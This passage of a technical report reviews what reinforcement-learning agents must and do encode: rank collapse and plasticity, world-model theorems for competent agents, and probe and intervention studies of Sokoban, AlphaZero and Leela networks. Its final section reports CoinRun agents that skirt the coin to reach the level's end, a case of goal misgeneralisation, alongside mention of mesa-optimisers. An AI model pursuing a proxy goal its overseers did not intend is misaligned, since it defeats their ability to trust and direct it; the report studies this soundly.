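Sparse rewards can have a similar effect. Before the agent on the chain finds any reward, each update multiplies its estimates by the discount and the transition matrix. After ten updates under the random policy, the constant part of the estimates has shrunk to 35% of its initial size, but the slope and the peak have shrunk to 0.03% of theirs. The targets are then almost the same in every state, so training does little to preserve features that distinguish the states.

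Low rank does no harm while the remaining features fit the current values, but it can when the targets change. If the chain's features have shrunk to the constant and the slope, and the reward moves from the right end to the middle, new weights on the last layer can't fit the new values. The encoder itself has to change, and it may no longer be able to. For example, a common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every observation, the unit receives no gradient and stays off. Researchers call a network's declining ability to fit new targets "loss of plasticity".

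Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, tested how many dimensions agents need by compressing the encoder's output $z$. A fixed random matrix $B$ with orthonormal columns maps $z$ to a code $B^\top z$ with $k$ entries, and the rest of the network receives only this code. They ran each configuration ten times.

| Tasks | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Classic control problems | Two entries matched the normal agent, one did clearly worse |
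| MinAtar | One to three entries were enough |
| Five Atari games, four simulated robot tasks | A small number, different for each task, was enough |
| Ten robot-arm tasks at once | 24 entries did slightly better than no bottleneck |

On the humanoid robot with an eight-entry bottleneck, widening the encoder made little difference.

Todorov and Sabatelli read these results as indirect evidence that values are approximately linear and low-rank in the features the encoder learns, because they argue that small bottlenecks would otherwise hurt performance. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a powerful encoder can compute the action values itself and pass them through the bottleneck, one entry per action, however complicated the environment is. The experiments do show that an agent can learn through a very narrow code, which is more useful in practice.

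They also compared the fixed bottleneck with one trained with the rest of the network. On the humanoid, the trainable version did slightly better when the bottleneck was small. On the Atari game Phoenix, with a larger bottleneck, the trainable version collapsed as its effective rank dropped sharply, while the fixed version kept working. A fixed matrix of random Gaussian entries did worse than $B$ on the humanoid, and the size of its features grew rapidly. But for an encoder output of 256 numbers, a standard Gaussian matrix produces codes about 16 times as large as $B$ does, so the difference may be due to scale as much as to orthogonality. Layer normalisation, which greatly improved DeepMDP in the tests by Luo and colleagues, also controls scale.

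The agents without a bottleneck learned successfully despite a fairly low effective rank, so a low rank alone doesn't predict failure. A sudden drop in rank is a better warning sign, though on Phoenix the drop coincided with the collapse and could as easily be a result of it as a cause. To tell which, one would have to restore the rank during training without changing the scale of the features, and see whether the agent recovers.

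## What must any competent agent encode?

So far, this report has covered what designers should train an encoder to keep. Several theorems show what an agent must encode if it performs well, regardless of how its designers built and trained it.

### Belief states

Suppose a cloud hides the fruit, which is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. The agent gets three blurry glimpses, each showing the correct side 80% of the time, and then picks a side. It earns +1 if its pick is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

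There are two hidden states, so the belief state is a single number $b$, the probability that the fruit is on the left. A glimpse of the fruit on the left changes it to

$$b' = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}.$$

Starting from 0.5, successive glimpses on the left raise the belief to 0.8, 0.94 and 0.985. A glimpse on the right cancels one on the left, so two left glimpses and one right glimpse give 0.8 in any order. In general, after action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief in hidden state $s'$ is proportional to $\Omega(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$, where $\Omega(o\mid s')$ is the chance of observing $o$ in $s'$.

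If two histories lead to the same belief, every future observation and reward has the same probability after either one, whatever the agent does next, so the same plan is best after both. The agent can also update the belief without rereading the history. The belief state therefore meets the observation-predictive condition, which Ni and colleagues put first in their ordering.

The agent can often act just as well with less than its full belief. Three glimpses can produce eight histories and four beliefs (0.985, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.015), but the agent has only two actions, so at the end it needs just one bit, for the side that appeared more often. Suppose it can also decline to choose and receive a certain reward of 0.7. Going left earns $2b-1$ on average, which is 0.97 at a belief of 0.985 but only 0.6 at a belief of 0.8. The agent now has to distinguish these two beliefs, because it should go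 left at 0.985 and decline at 0.8.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, credits Sondik's 1971 thesis and Kaelbling and colleagues with the result that beliefs are enough for optimal control. Nayebi points out that this result shows an optimal agent *can* work from beliefs, but leaves open whether it has to.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim that good control requires a model is the title of a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their argument has three premises:

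1. A system is in one of several states. A regulator picks a response that may depend on the state, and the state and response together determine an outcome.
2. A good regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.
3. The regulator is not "unnecessarily complex", meaning that it doesn't vary its response in a given state when a single response would do.

These premises imply that the regulator always gives the same response in the same state. Suppose two states are equally likely, the outcome in state 1 is always A, and the regulator can produce A or B in state 2. If it chooses between them with equal probability, the outcomes have an entropy of 0.81 bits. If it always produces A, the entropy is zero. In general, mixing different outcomes in one state never helps, and the third premise rules out mixing responses that lead to the same outcome. The response is therefore a function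 of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because this function maps the system's states onto the regulator's.

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the third premise excludes some good regulators, so the theorem doesn't cover "every" one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the function may be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing in every state counts as a model. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, because an agent that always misses the fruit has an outcome entropy of zero, just like one that always catches it.

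### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues kept the idea but changed what "model" means. They describe an agent as a machine whose internal state determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the two never leave once they are in it.

A thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. The temperature rises by one degree each step if the heater is on and falls by one if it is off. The sensor reads "cold" up to 20 degrees and "warm" from 21, and the thermostat switches the heater on after a cold reading and off after a warm one. If the heater is on at 19 or 20 degrees, or off at 21 or 22, the next step always leads to another of these four combinations of temperature and heater setting.

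An observer can now interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. If the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, heating brings it to 20 or 21, and a warm reading then rules out 20. The thermostat switches off, which stands for "21 or 22" even though the evidence supports exactly 21, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

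They prove that such an interpretation exists for every good regulator. If $R$ is the set of combinations of states that the agent and environment never leave, the belief attributed to agent state $x$ is the set of environment states $y$ for which $(x,y)$ is in $R$. Requiring the pair to stay in $R$ after each step is then the same as requiring the beliefs to update correctly. The proof covers deterministic systems in discrete time and does not require the agent to observe its environment fully.

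The observer has to choose $R$, and different choices lead to different beliefs. For the thermostat, "on at 20" and "off at 21" also form a set that the system never leaves. An observer who picks this smaller set would describe the same thermostat as certain of the temperature. The model can also be trivial. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, whose supposed belief never changes because it has only one internal state. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and regard the model as belonging to the observer as much as to the system. Their theorem therefore puts almost no constraint on what an agent must encode.

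### Reading a world model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues reached a much stronger conclusion by requiring much more of the agent. Their environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. The environment has no reward function. The agent receives a goal $\psi$ and the history so far, and picks an action.

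The simplest goals are to have a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals string these together in a fixed order, and the *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report it". The agent is competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of at most that depth,

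$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{success under } \pi).$$

With $\delta=0.1$, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible policy.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out the transition probabilities from its choices. Suppose the paddle sticks, and pushing it left from column 3 moves it with an unknown probability $p$. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press button A and then push the paddle left from column 3 ten times, succeeding if the paddle moves *at most* $k$ times. Or it can press button B and then make the same ten pushes, succeeding if the paddle moves *more than* $k$ times. We repeat the query with different values of $k$ and record only which button the agent presses.

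If $p=0.3$, the chance of at most two moves is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal agent therefore picks "more than" for $k=2$ and "at most" for $k=3$. From this switch alone, we can infer that $p$ lies between about 0.26 and 0.36.

A less reliable agent may switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. The error bound follows in three steps, with $N$ attempts instead of ten:

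1. Find a $k$ for which the agent picks "more than $k-1$" in one query and "at most $k$" in the next. One must exist, because at the extremes one of the alternatives is impossible.
2. The two alternatives in a query have probabilities that add up to 1. By the competence condition, the one the agent picks must have a probability of at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. So $k$ can't be far out in either tail of the distribution of moves.
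3. The number of moves has mean $Np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, $k$ is within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the mean.

Dividing by $N$ turns this into a bound on the error in $p$. Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first button uses one, so the depth is $n=2N+1$, and

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

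The table gives this bound for $p=0.3$.

| Goal depth $n$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

An agent that succeeds at deep enough goals must encode accurate transition probabilities, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy. Rare transitions are an exception. For a transition with probability $p=0.001$, the error bound at depth 2,001 and $\delta=0.1$ is about 0.001, which is as large as $p$ itself, so the agent may treat the transition as impossible.

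An agent with only one-step goals need not encode transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices, even when optimal, place no limits on any single transition probability. For example, if all actions in an environment have the same effect, every choice is optimal for every one-step goal, whatever that effect is, so the choices are consistent with any probabilities. Longer goals provide more information because the agent can commit to one of two outcomes with its first action, and its choice shows which outcome is more likely.

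Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. Their error was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the goal depth that the agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4%.

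The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at goals about every state, including parts of the state that no one cares about. If the state of the paddle game includes the background, the agent must be good at goals such as "wait for scene 7, then bet on whether scene 8 follows". It must therefore encode how the background changes, which a bisimulation would discard. The theorem does not apply to an agent that only has to catch fruit. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals, but that subset still includes goals for each transition the proof recovers.

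They conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is right in that a general agent must learn the transition probabilities. But the theorem doesn't restrict how the agent learns them, so model-free training, in which an agent learns a policy without being trained to predict its environment, may still produce a general agent.

### Random policies and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

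For agents that randomise, the failure rate $\delta$ must be below ½. An agent that flips a coin between the two alternatives succeeds half the time whatever $k$ is. It therefore meets the competence condition at $\delta=½$ for these goals and reveals nothing. Below ½, the agent must favour the likelier alternative whenever the gap between them is large enough, so we can look for the point where its preference changes. The bound becomes

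$$|\hat p-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac1N, \qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For $p=0.3$, $\delta=0.1$ and 100 attempts, this is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

The same bound holds if the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks identical to it. This is less impressive than it sounds because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, and no policy can do better. Its only real decision is which button to press first. Cifuentes also defines the goals in terms of hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to observations, and all states looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. Cifuentes suggests that adding a time penalty could also make the result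 false.

Another theorem in the paper uses much simpler goals. The "at most $k$" alternative combines a huge number of sequences, one for each order in which the paddle could move or stick. Cifuentes instead asks the agent to choose between single runs, such as "the paddle moves once" and "the paddle sticks three times in a row". If the paddle moves with probability $p=0.3$, the chance of it sticking three times in a row is 34%, and four times 24%. An optimal agent therefore prefers three sticks to one move, but prefers one move to four sticks, so $p$ must lie between about 0.28 and 0.32. This range is narrower than the one ten attempts gave before. The error falls roughly as $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

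Nayebi relaxes a different assumption and requires low regret only on average over the queries. Regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent fails to achieve. One version of the bound on the average error is about $1.73/\sqrt n + 1.5\,\bar\delta$, where $n$ is now the number of attempts and $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, whereas the entire worst-case bound does.

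There are also facts about the environment that no agent needs to know, however competent. Nayebi compares an environment where a coin flip alone decides the next state with one where one of the two actions reverses the result of the flip. In both, each action leads to each state half the time. But if the agent took one action and landed in state 1, the other action with the same flip would also have led to state 1 in the first environment, and to state 0 in the second. An agent can be optimal for every goal without encoding which environment it is in.

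### What memory must distinguish

To determine what an agent must remember, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. A test is a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "wait two steps, and the fruit appears on the left". The agent bets for or against the result before the actions are carried out. The agent's memory $M$ is whatever it computes from the history, and its bets depend on the history only through $M$.

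Suppose two histories end with the same picture of a cloud. After one of them the fruit will appear on the left with probability 0.9, and after the other with probability 0.1. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must bet on the left with the same probability $q$ each time. It makes the wrong bet with probability $1-q$ after one history and $q$ after the other, which averages ½ for any $q$. It wins half its bets when it could have won 90%, so its regret is $1-0.5/0.9\approx 0.44$.

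Nayebi's theorem extends this calculation to any set of histories and tests. Let $w$ be how often a randomly drawn pair of histories and a test combine in this way, with the same memory but opposite correct bets, each at least $\gamma$ away from a coin flip. The average regret is then at least

$$w\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

If cases like the cloud example, where $\gamma=0.4$, make up a tenth of the evaluation, merging their histories causes an average regret of at least 0.044. An agent with lower average regret must distinguish at least some of those histories.

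The agent doesn't need to store exact probabilities to choose correctly between even-odds bets. Nayebi proves this with an example where the correct bets are the same whether a hidden state has probability 0.6 or 0.9. The probability does matter if the agent must choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance $\lambda$ of winning. The $\lambda$ at which it switches shows how likely it considers the result. The sure 0.7 in the glimpse example had the same effect. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and average regret $\bar\delta_K$, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most $2\bar\delta_K + 1/(4K^2)$. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05 for an agent with no regret and 0.15 for one with an average regret of 0.01.

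The paper contains no experiments. Its tasks are themselves questions about the future, so it isn't surprising that answering them well requires predictive information. Nayebi states that an agent need not preserve distinctions that its tasks never test. The paper also shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories match up to a relabelling. This result depends heavily on the second condition, which a trained network may well violate by remembering things it doesn't need.

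### One fork, two environments

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers ordinary control tasks instead of bets. The agent is in one of several environments but isn't told which. The paper assumes that two of these environments share a state that every nearly optimal policy is likely to reach, and that no action there is good enough in both. If one were, the agent could take it without knowing which of the two environments it was in.

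Suppose a policy reaches the shared state at time $t$ with probability at least $\rho$, and a bad action there costs at least $g$ in value. If the policy's total loss is at most $\varepsilon$, it can choose a bad action at that state with probability at most

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^t g},$$

where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Its actions must therefore differ between the environments, and since they depend on the history only through memory, the memory must differ too. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memory is at least $1-\eta_1-\eta_2$. With $\rho=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $t=10$, $g=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ in both environments, it is at least 0.78, where 1 would mean that the memory always reveals the environment.

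To illustrate this, Yamin and colleagues built ForkWorld, a corridor that leads to a fork. The agent must reach the end of the upper or lower arm, depending on its goal. In half the episodes, the *up* and *down* buttons are swapped. They trained each agent eight times, then tested whether a probe could tell from the agent's activations at the fork which environment the agent was in.

| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on later visits to the fork |
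| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Last few states and actions | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent, states only | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent, states and actions | 78% | 100% |
| Told the environment, no memory | 100% | not reported |
| Told the environment, recurrent | 78% | not reported |

On the first visit, the probe did no better than chance for any of the first four agents. An agent has to press a button and see where it goes before it can know whether the buttons are swapped. After the agents with memory did this, the probe could decode the answer from their activations. The recurrent agent that was told which environment it was in did no better than the one that had to find out, so the recurrent agents' failures probably come more from training difficulties than from missing information.

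These experiments don't really test the theorem. Its condition compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, which presses the right button on its first visit. No agent can do that reliably in both environments without being told which one it is in, so the agents that had to find out couldn't meet the condition. The low score of the agent without memory doesn't follow from the theorem either, since pressing a button at random and committing to that arm would succeed half the time.

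Yamin and colleagues also prove that memory can contain a local world model. If memory is enough to predict the values of certain "probe goals" to within a small error, a decoder can recover approximate next-state probabilities from it. But they choose probe goals whose values are averages over the next state, so assuming that memory predicts these values already assumes most of the conclusion. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on the activations of the recurrent agent that saw only states predicted the wrong next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next state.

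### Recoverable, stored or used?

"The agent has a world model" can mean that someone could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour, that its activations contain them, or that it uses them to choose actions. The theorems support these claims to different degrees.

| Theorem | Recoverable from behaviour | Present in activations | Used to choose actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
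| Virgo and colleagues | Only as an observer's interpretation | Not shown | Not shown |
| Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes | Yes, the transition probabilities | Not at any single moment | Not shown |
| Nayebi, on memory | Not in general | Yes, some distinctions between histories | Yes, those distinctions |
| Yamin and colleagues, on memory | Not in general | Yes, which environment the agent is in | Yes, that distinction |

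Richens and colleagues argue that the activations of a general agent's network must encode a world model, because the policy is computed from them. This holds for the activations taken together over many goals, but the activations for any one goal only have to determine the next action. For example, an agent could look up its answers to the paddle queries in a table with one row for each $k$. One could infer $p$ from the row where the answer changes, but the agent reads only one row at a time and never computes $p$ or plans with it. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model.

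The theorems on memory are about what the agent has stored at a given moment. The history can affect the agent's actions only through its memory, so a difference in memory that is necessary for good performance must also affect what the agent does. But the memory need not be a belief state. An agent that stores all three glimpses of the fruit keeps every distinction the theorems require, even if it never computes a probability.

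Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by altering the relevant activations and checking whether its actions change as they would if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds correctly to such changes must already have a causal model. Their objection would apply to a proof that assumed the correct response, but in an experiment researchers measure the response, and an agent without a model can fail the test.

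## What do trained agents turn out to encode?

The theorems on memory show that a competent agent's activations must distinguish certain histories, but not how the network encodes the difference or what else it keeps. To find out, researchers record a trained agent's activations and test them for variables that might matter, mainly in two ways. A probe tests whether a variable can be easily read from the activations, and an intervention tests whether changing the variable in the activations changes what the agent does.

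### Probes, interventions and their controls

A linear probe scores each possible value of a variable with a weighted sum of the agent's activations and picks the value with the highest score. Researchers fit the probe's weights to recorded examples, without changing the agent, and then test the probe on new examples.

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of the examples have the same answer, a probe that always gives that answer is right 90% of the time. A large probe may compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network. Or the variable may be just as easy to read from the raw observation, in which case the network has only passed it on. Researchers therefore use small probes, use a score that weights rare and common answers equally, and train the same kind of probe on the raw observation for comparison.

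In the paddle game, a linear probe can read the fruit's column from the pixels, but not whether the fruit is directly above the paddle. Its score is one number for the fruit's column plus another for the paddle's. Across columns 1 and 2, the two cases where the columns match therefore have the same total score as the two where they differ, so the probe can't score both matching cases high and both mixed cases low. If a linear probe on the activations succeeds, then, the network has combined the two columns. A network with random weights might do this by accident, so probing an untrained network or an earlier stage of training is a useful further control.

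Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the agent uses the variable, so researchers also intervene. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest change to the activations that raises the probe's reading to a chosen level $\alpha$. If $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ the probe's weights, the new activations are

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\,\alpha - h\cdot p)}{\|p\|^2}\,p.$$

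With $p=(3,4)$, a present reading of 5 and a target of 30, this adds $p$ exactly once, because $\|p\|^2=25$.

Any large disturbance may change an agent's behaviour, so the natural control is to add a random vector of the same magnitude. A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the network may hold another copy of the information elsewhere.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that solves 97% of new puzzles, although nobody trained it to predict its environment. Its network, called a DRC, has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The network makes three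 passes, called ticks, through all three layers before each move.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent records two things about each square: the direction in which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The correct labels come from the rest of the episode, so the probes have to predict what the agent will do.

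The correct box answer is "never" for about nine squares in ten, by a rough calculation from the published scores, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, on which that probe would get only about 0.19. For each of the five possible answers, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The macro score is the average of the five F1 scores. The table gives the average macro F1 scores for the second layer.

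| Input to the probe | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One square of the observation | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations at one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the observation | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations in a 3 × 3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The activations at a single square are almost as informative as those of the whole patch, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square. The baseline probes see only a small part of the board, so their low scores show that the network has gathered and combined information from other squares. They do not show that the observation lacks this information.

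Another hypothesis, that the agent stores a timed list of moves, failed the same test. If the agent stored such a list, a probe should be able to read the action it will take in, say, five steps. Even with a whole layer as input, these probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the observation.

To see how plans form, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose from tick to tick. In the paper's examples, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Some routes disappear when they turn out to be blocked, and when the routes of two boxes lead to the same target, one box gets a new route. The network also formed routes between boxes and targets on boards from which the agent was missing.

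The interventions used puzzles designed with a short route and a long one. Each intervention added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares of the short route and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. There were 200 puzzles of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
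| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own route, probe vectors | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's own route, random vectors | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Random vectors also often drove the agent onto the long route, and their success varied greatly from one vector to another, so the 56% in the first layer is less impressive than it looks.

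Another set of 200 puzzles avoids this ambiguity, because a disturbance can easily cause a detour but is much less likely to solve a puzzle. In each puzzle, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box. The agent solved none of them without extra computation time. When Bush and colleagues added vectors for the correct plan, it solved puzzles it would otherwise have failed.

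Bush and colleagues found similar results in DRC networks of other sizes and, more tentatively, in an ordinary feedforward network. All these networks keep a separate set of activations for each square, which makes a plan stored square by square easy to find. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it remains an open question whether a generic agent in a generic environment also learns to plan.

### From probes to circuits

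Taufeeque and colleagues studied a separately trained DRC network at about the same time as Bush and colleagues. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked with both groups, so they are not fully independent. The 2024 study measured how well probes predicted the future and how often an intervention changed the agent's action as intended. For the "best case", the researchers tried every alternative and counted a success if any of them worked.

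| Variable | Probe's F1 | Interventions that worked | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box's direction | 0.86 | 49% | 83% |
| Agent's direction | 0.72 | 7% | 21% |
| Which box comes next | 0.74 | 6% | 15% |
| Which target comes next | 0.54 | 5% | 13% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, and interventions with either rarely worked. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether intervening with it will change the agent's behaviour.

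The low score for the agent's direction seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who could redirect the agent almost every time. This may be because, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later noted in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the agent's planned direction affects its moves only when it is not pushing a box. Their tests included moves with and without a box, whereas the puzzles that Bush and colleagues built for this test required the agent to walk to a different part of the board, so its own route mattered.

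The 2025 paper goes beyond probes and works out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one number per square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The network builds a route in four steps:

1. It activates path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
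2. Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, pass the activation on to neighbouring squares, forward from a box and backward from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase it.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

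A separate group of long-term channels holds plans for later. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the second box's direction stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

Several experiments support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10%, whereas erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41%. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, cutting the weights that let "down" and "right" suppress each other left both routes active. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where routes are short. Multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 made longer routes stable, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 puzzle.

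The paper also claims that earlier probes had found representations that predict behaviour without causing it. For the agent's direction, setting the path channels directly had a success rate of 53%, compared with 21% for using the probes. For boxes, the rates were 86% and 83%, a difference within the margins of error, so the claim holds mainly for the agent's own movements.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 study defined search as forming several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. It found no sign that the network compares plans this way, though with low confidence. The 2025 paper found two complete routes active at once and a mechanism that selects one. But the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually selects the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. It therefore selects among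 plans without calculating the reward of each, although the paper presents it as an example of a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

The evidence is clearer on world models. The kernels encode where a push takes a box, and the negative values exclude impossible pushes. This is part of a transition model, and the network uses it to choose actions. The theorems on general agents could not establish that use. The main features of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts, but all of them played Sokoban.

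### Beliefs in recurrent networks

Unlike a Sokoban agent, which sees the whole board, an agent that sees only part of its environment could in principle use its memory to track the belief state. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five types of recurrent network to estimate action values and repeatedly measured the mutual information between each network's memory and the correct belief.

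In the simplest environment, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, then has to walk there and turn towards it. A corridor of length 50 has 51 positions and the treasure has two possible locations, which makes 102 states and limits the mutual information to $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Across networks and stages of training, the correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82. It was between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other tests, which included a longer corridor, random movements and a walk up a mountain with only a noisy altitude reading.

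No network with less than 5 bits earned the highest return in the first maze, but an agent that recognises the crossroads can act optimally with 1 bit of memory, for the treasure's side. A network that counted its steps perfectly but forgot the side would have about 5.67 bits and still have to guess at the crossroads. The networks probably encode position because they were trained to estimate the treasure's discounted value, which depends on how far away it is.

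Lambrechts and colleagues then added irrelevant variables that drifted at random, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the agent's memory came to hold less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had found an optimal policy. Learning values can therefore partly filter out exogenous noise without a separate objective. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, however, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant state.

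The estimates are lower bounds, so part of the fall could be because the information became harder for the estimator to extract. Agents with more information about the belief also tend to do better, but the experiments include no interventions, so they don't show that the agents act on that information. The method needs a known model of the environment to calculate the correct belief, which limits it to fairly simple problems.

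### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, which a search algorithm uses to choose a move. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on this network for human chess concepts, including terms from the chess program Stockfish's evaluation function, such as material and king safety. Many of these concepts became readable during training. McGrath and colleagues also approximated AlphaZero's evaluations with a weighted count of the pieces, and the weights approached the conventional piece values, such as about five pawns for a rook.

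The piece values show that material affects the network's evaluation. For most other concepts, the evidence comes from probes, which can't distinguish a concept the network uses from one that is only correlated with something it uses. Probing for human concepts also can't reveal concepts that humans don't have.

Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and finding directions in the activations that separated the two. They kept a concept only if training another network on examples of it made that network choose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. This test shows that the concepts carry information about good moves. After studying examples of the remaining concepts, four leading grandmasters solved more of the test positions. Their improvement is encouraging, but with only four players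 it is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

Jenner and colleagues (2024) combined probes with interventions on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They ran its network without search. In selected puzzles, a probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also replaced the activations at that move's square with activations from an altered position. This disrupted the network's choice of current move far more than the same change at most other squares. The results suggest that the network looks ahead in sharp tactical positions, but not necessarily in quiet ones.

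### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can encode its apparent goal and still pursue something else. In the video game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the right end of the level in the standard version. Hilton and colleagues (2020) found directions in an agent's activations that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and traced their effects on the agent's value estimates. When they edited the weights to make the network blind to buzzsaws, the agent ran into them more often, which confirmed that it had used the buzzsaw feature to avoid them.

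Such an agent has not necessarily learned to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) tested similar agents on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

During the original training, reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same actions, so the reward didn't favor either goal. Even if a probe could find the coin's position in such an agent, and the coin raised the agent's value estimate, the agent might still be heading for the end of the level. Tests on the training levels couldn't reveal which goal it was pursuing, so researchers have to separate the two, either by moving the coin or by changing only the activations that represent it.

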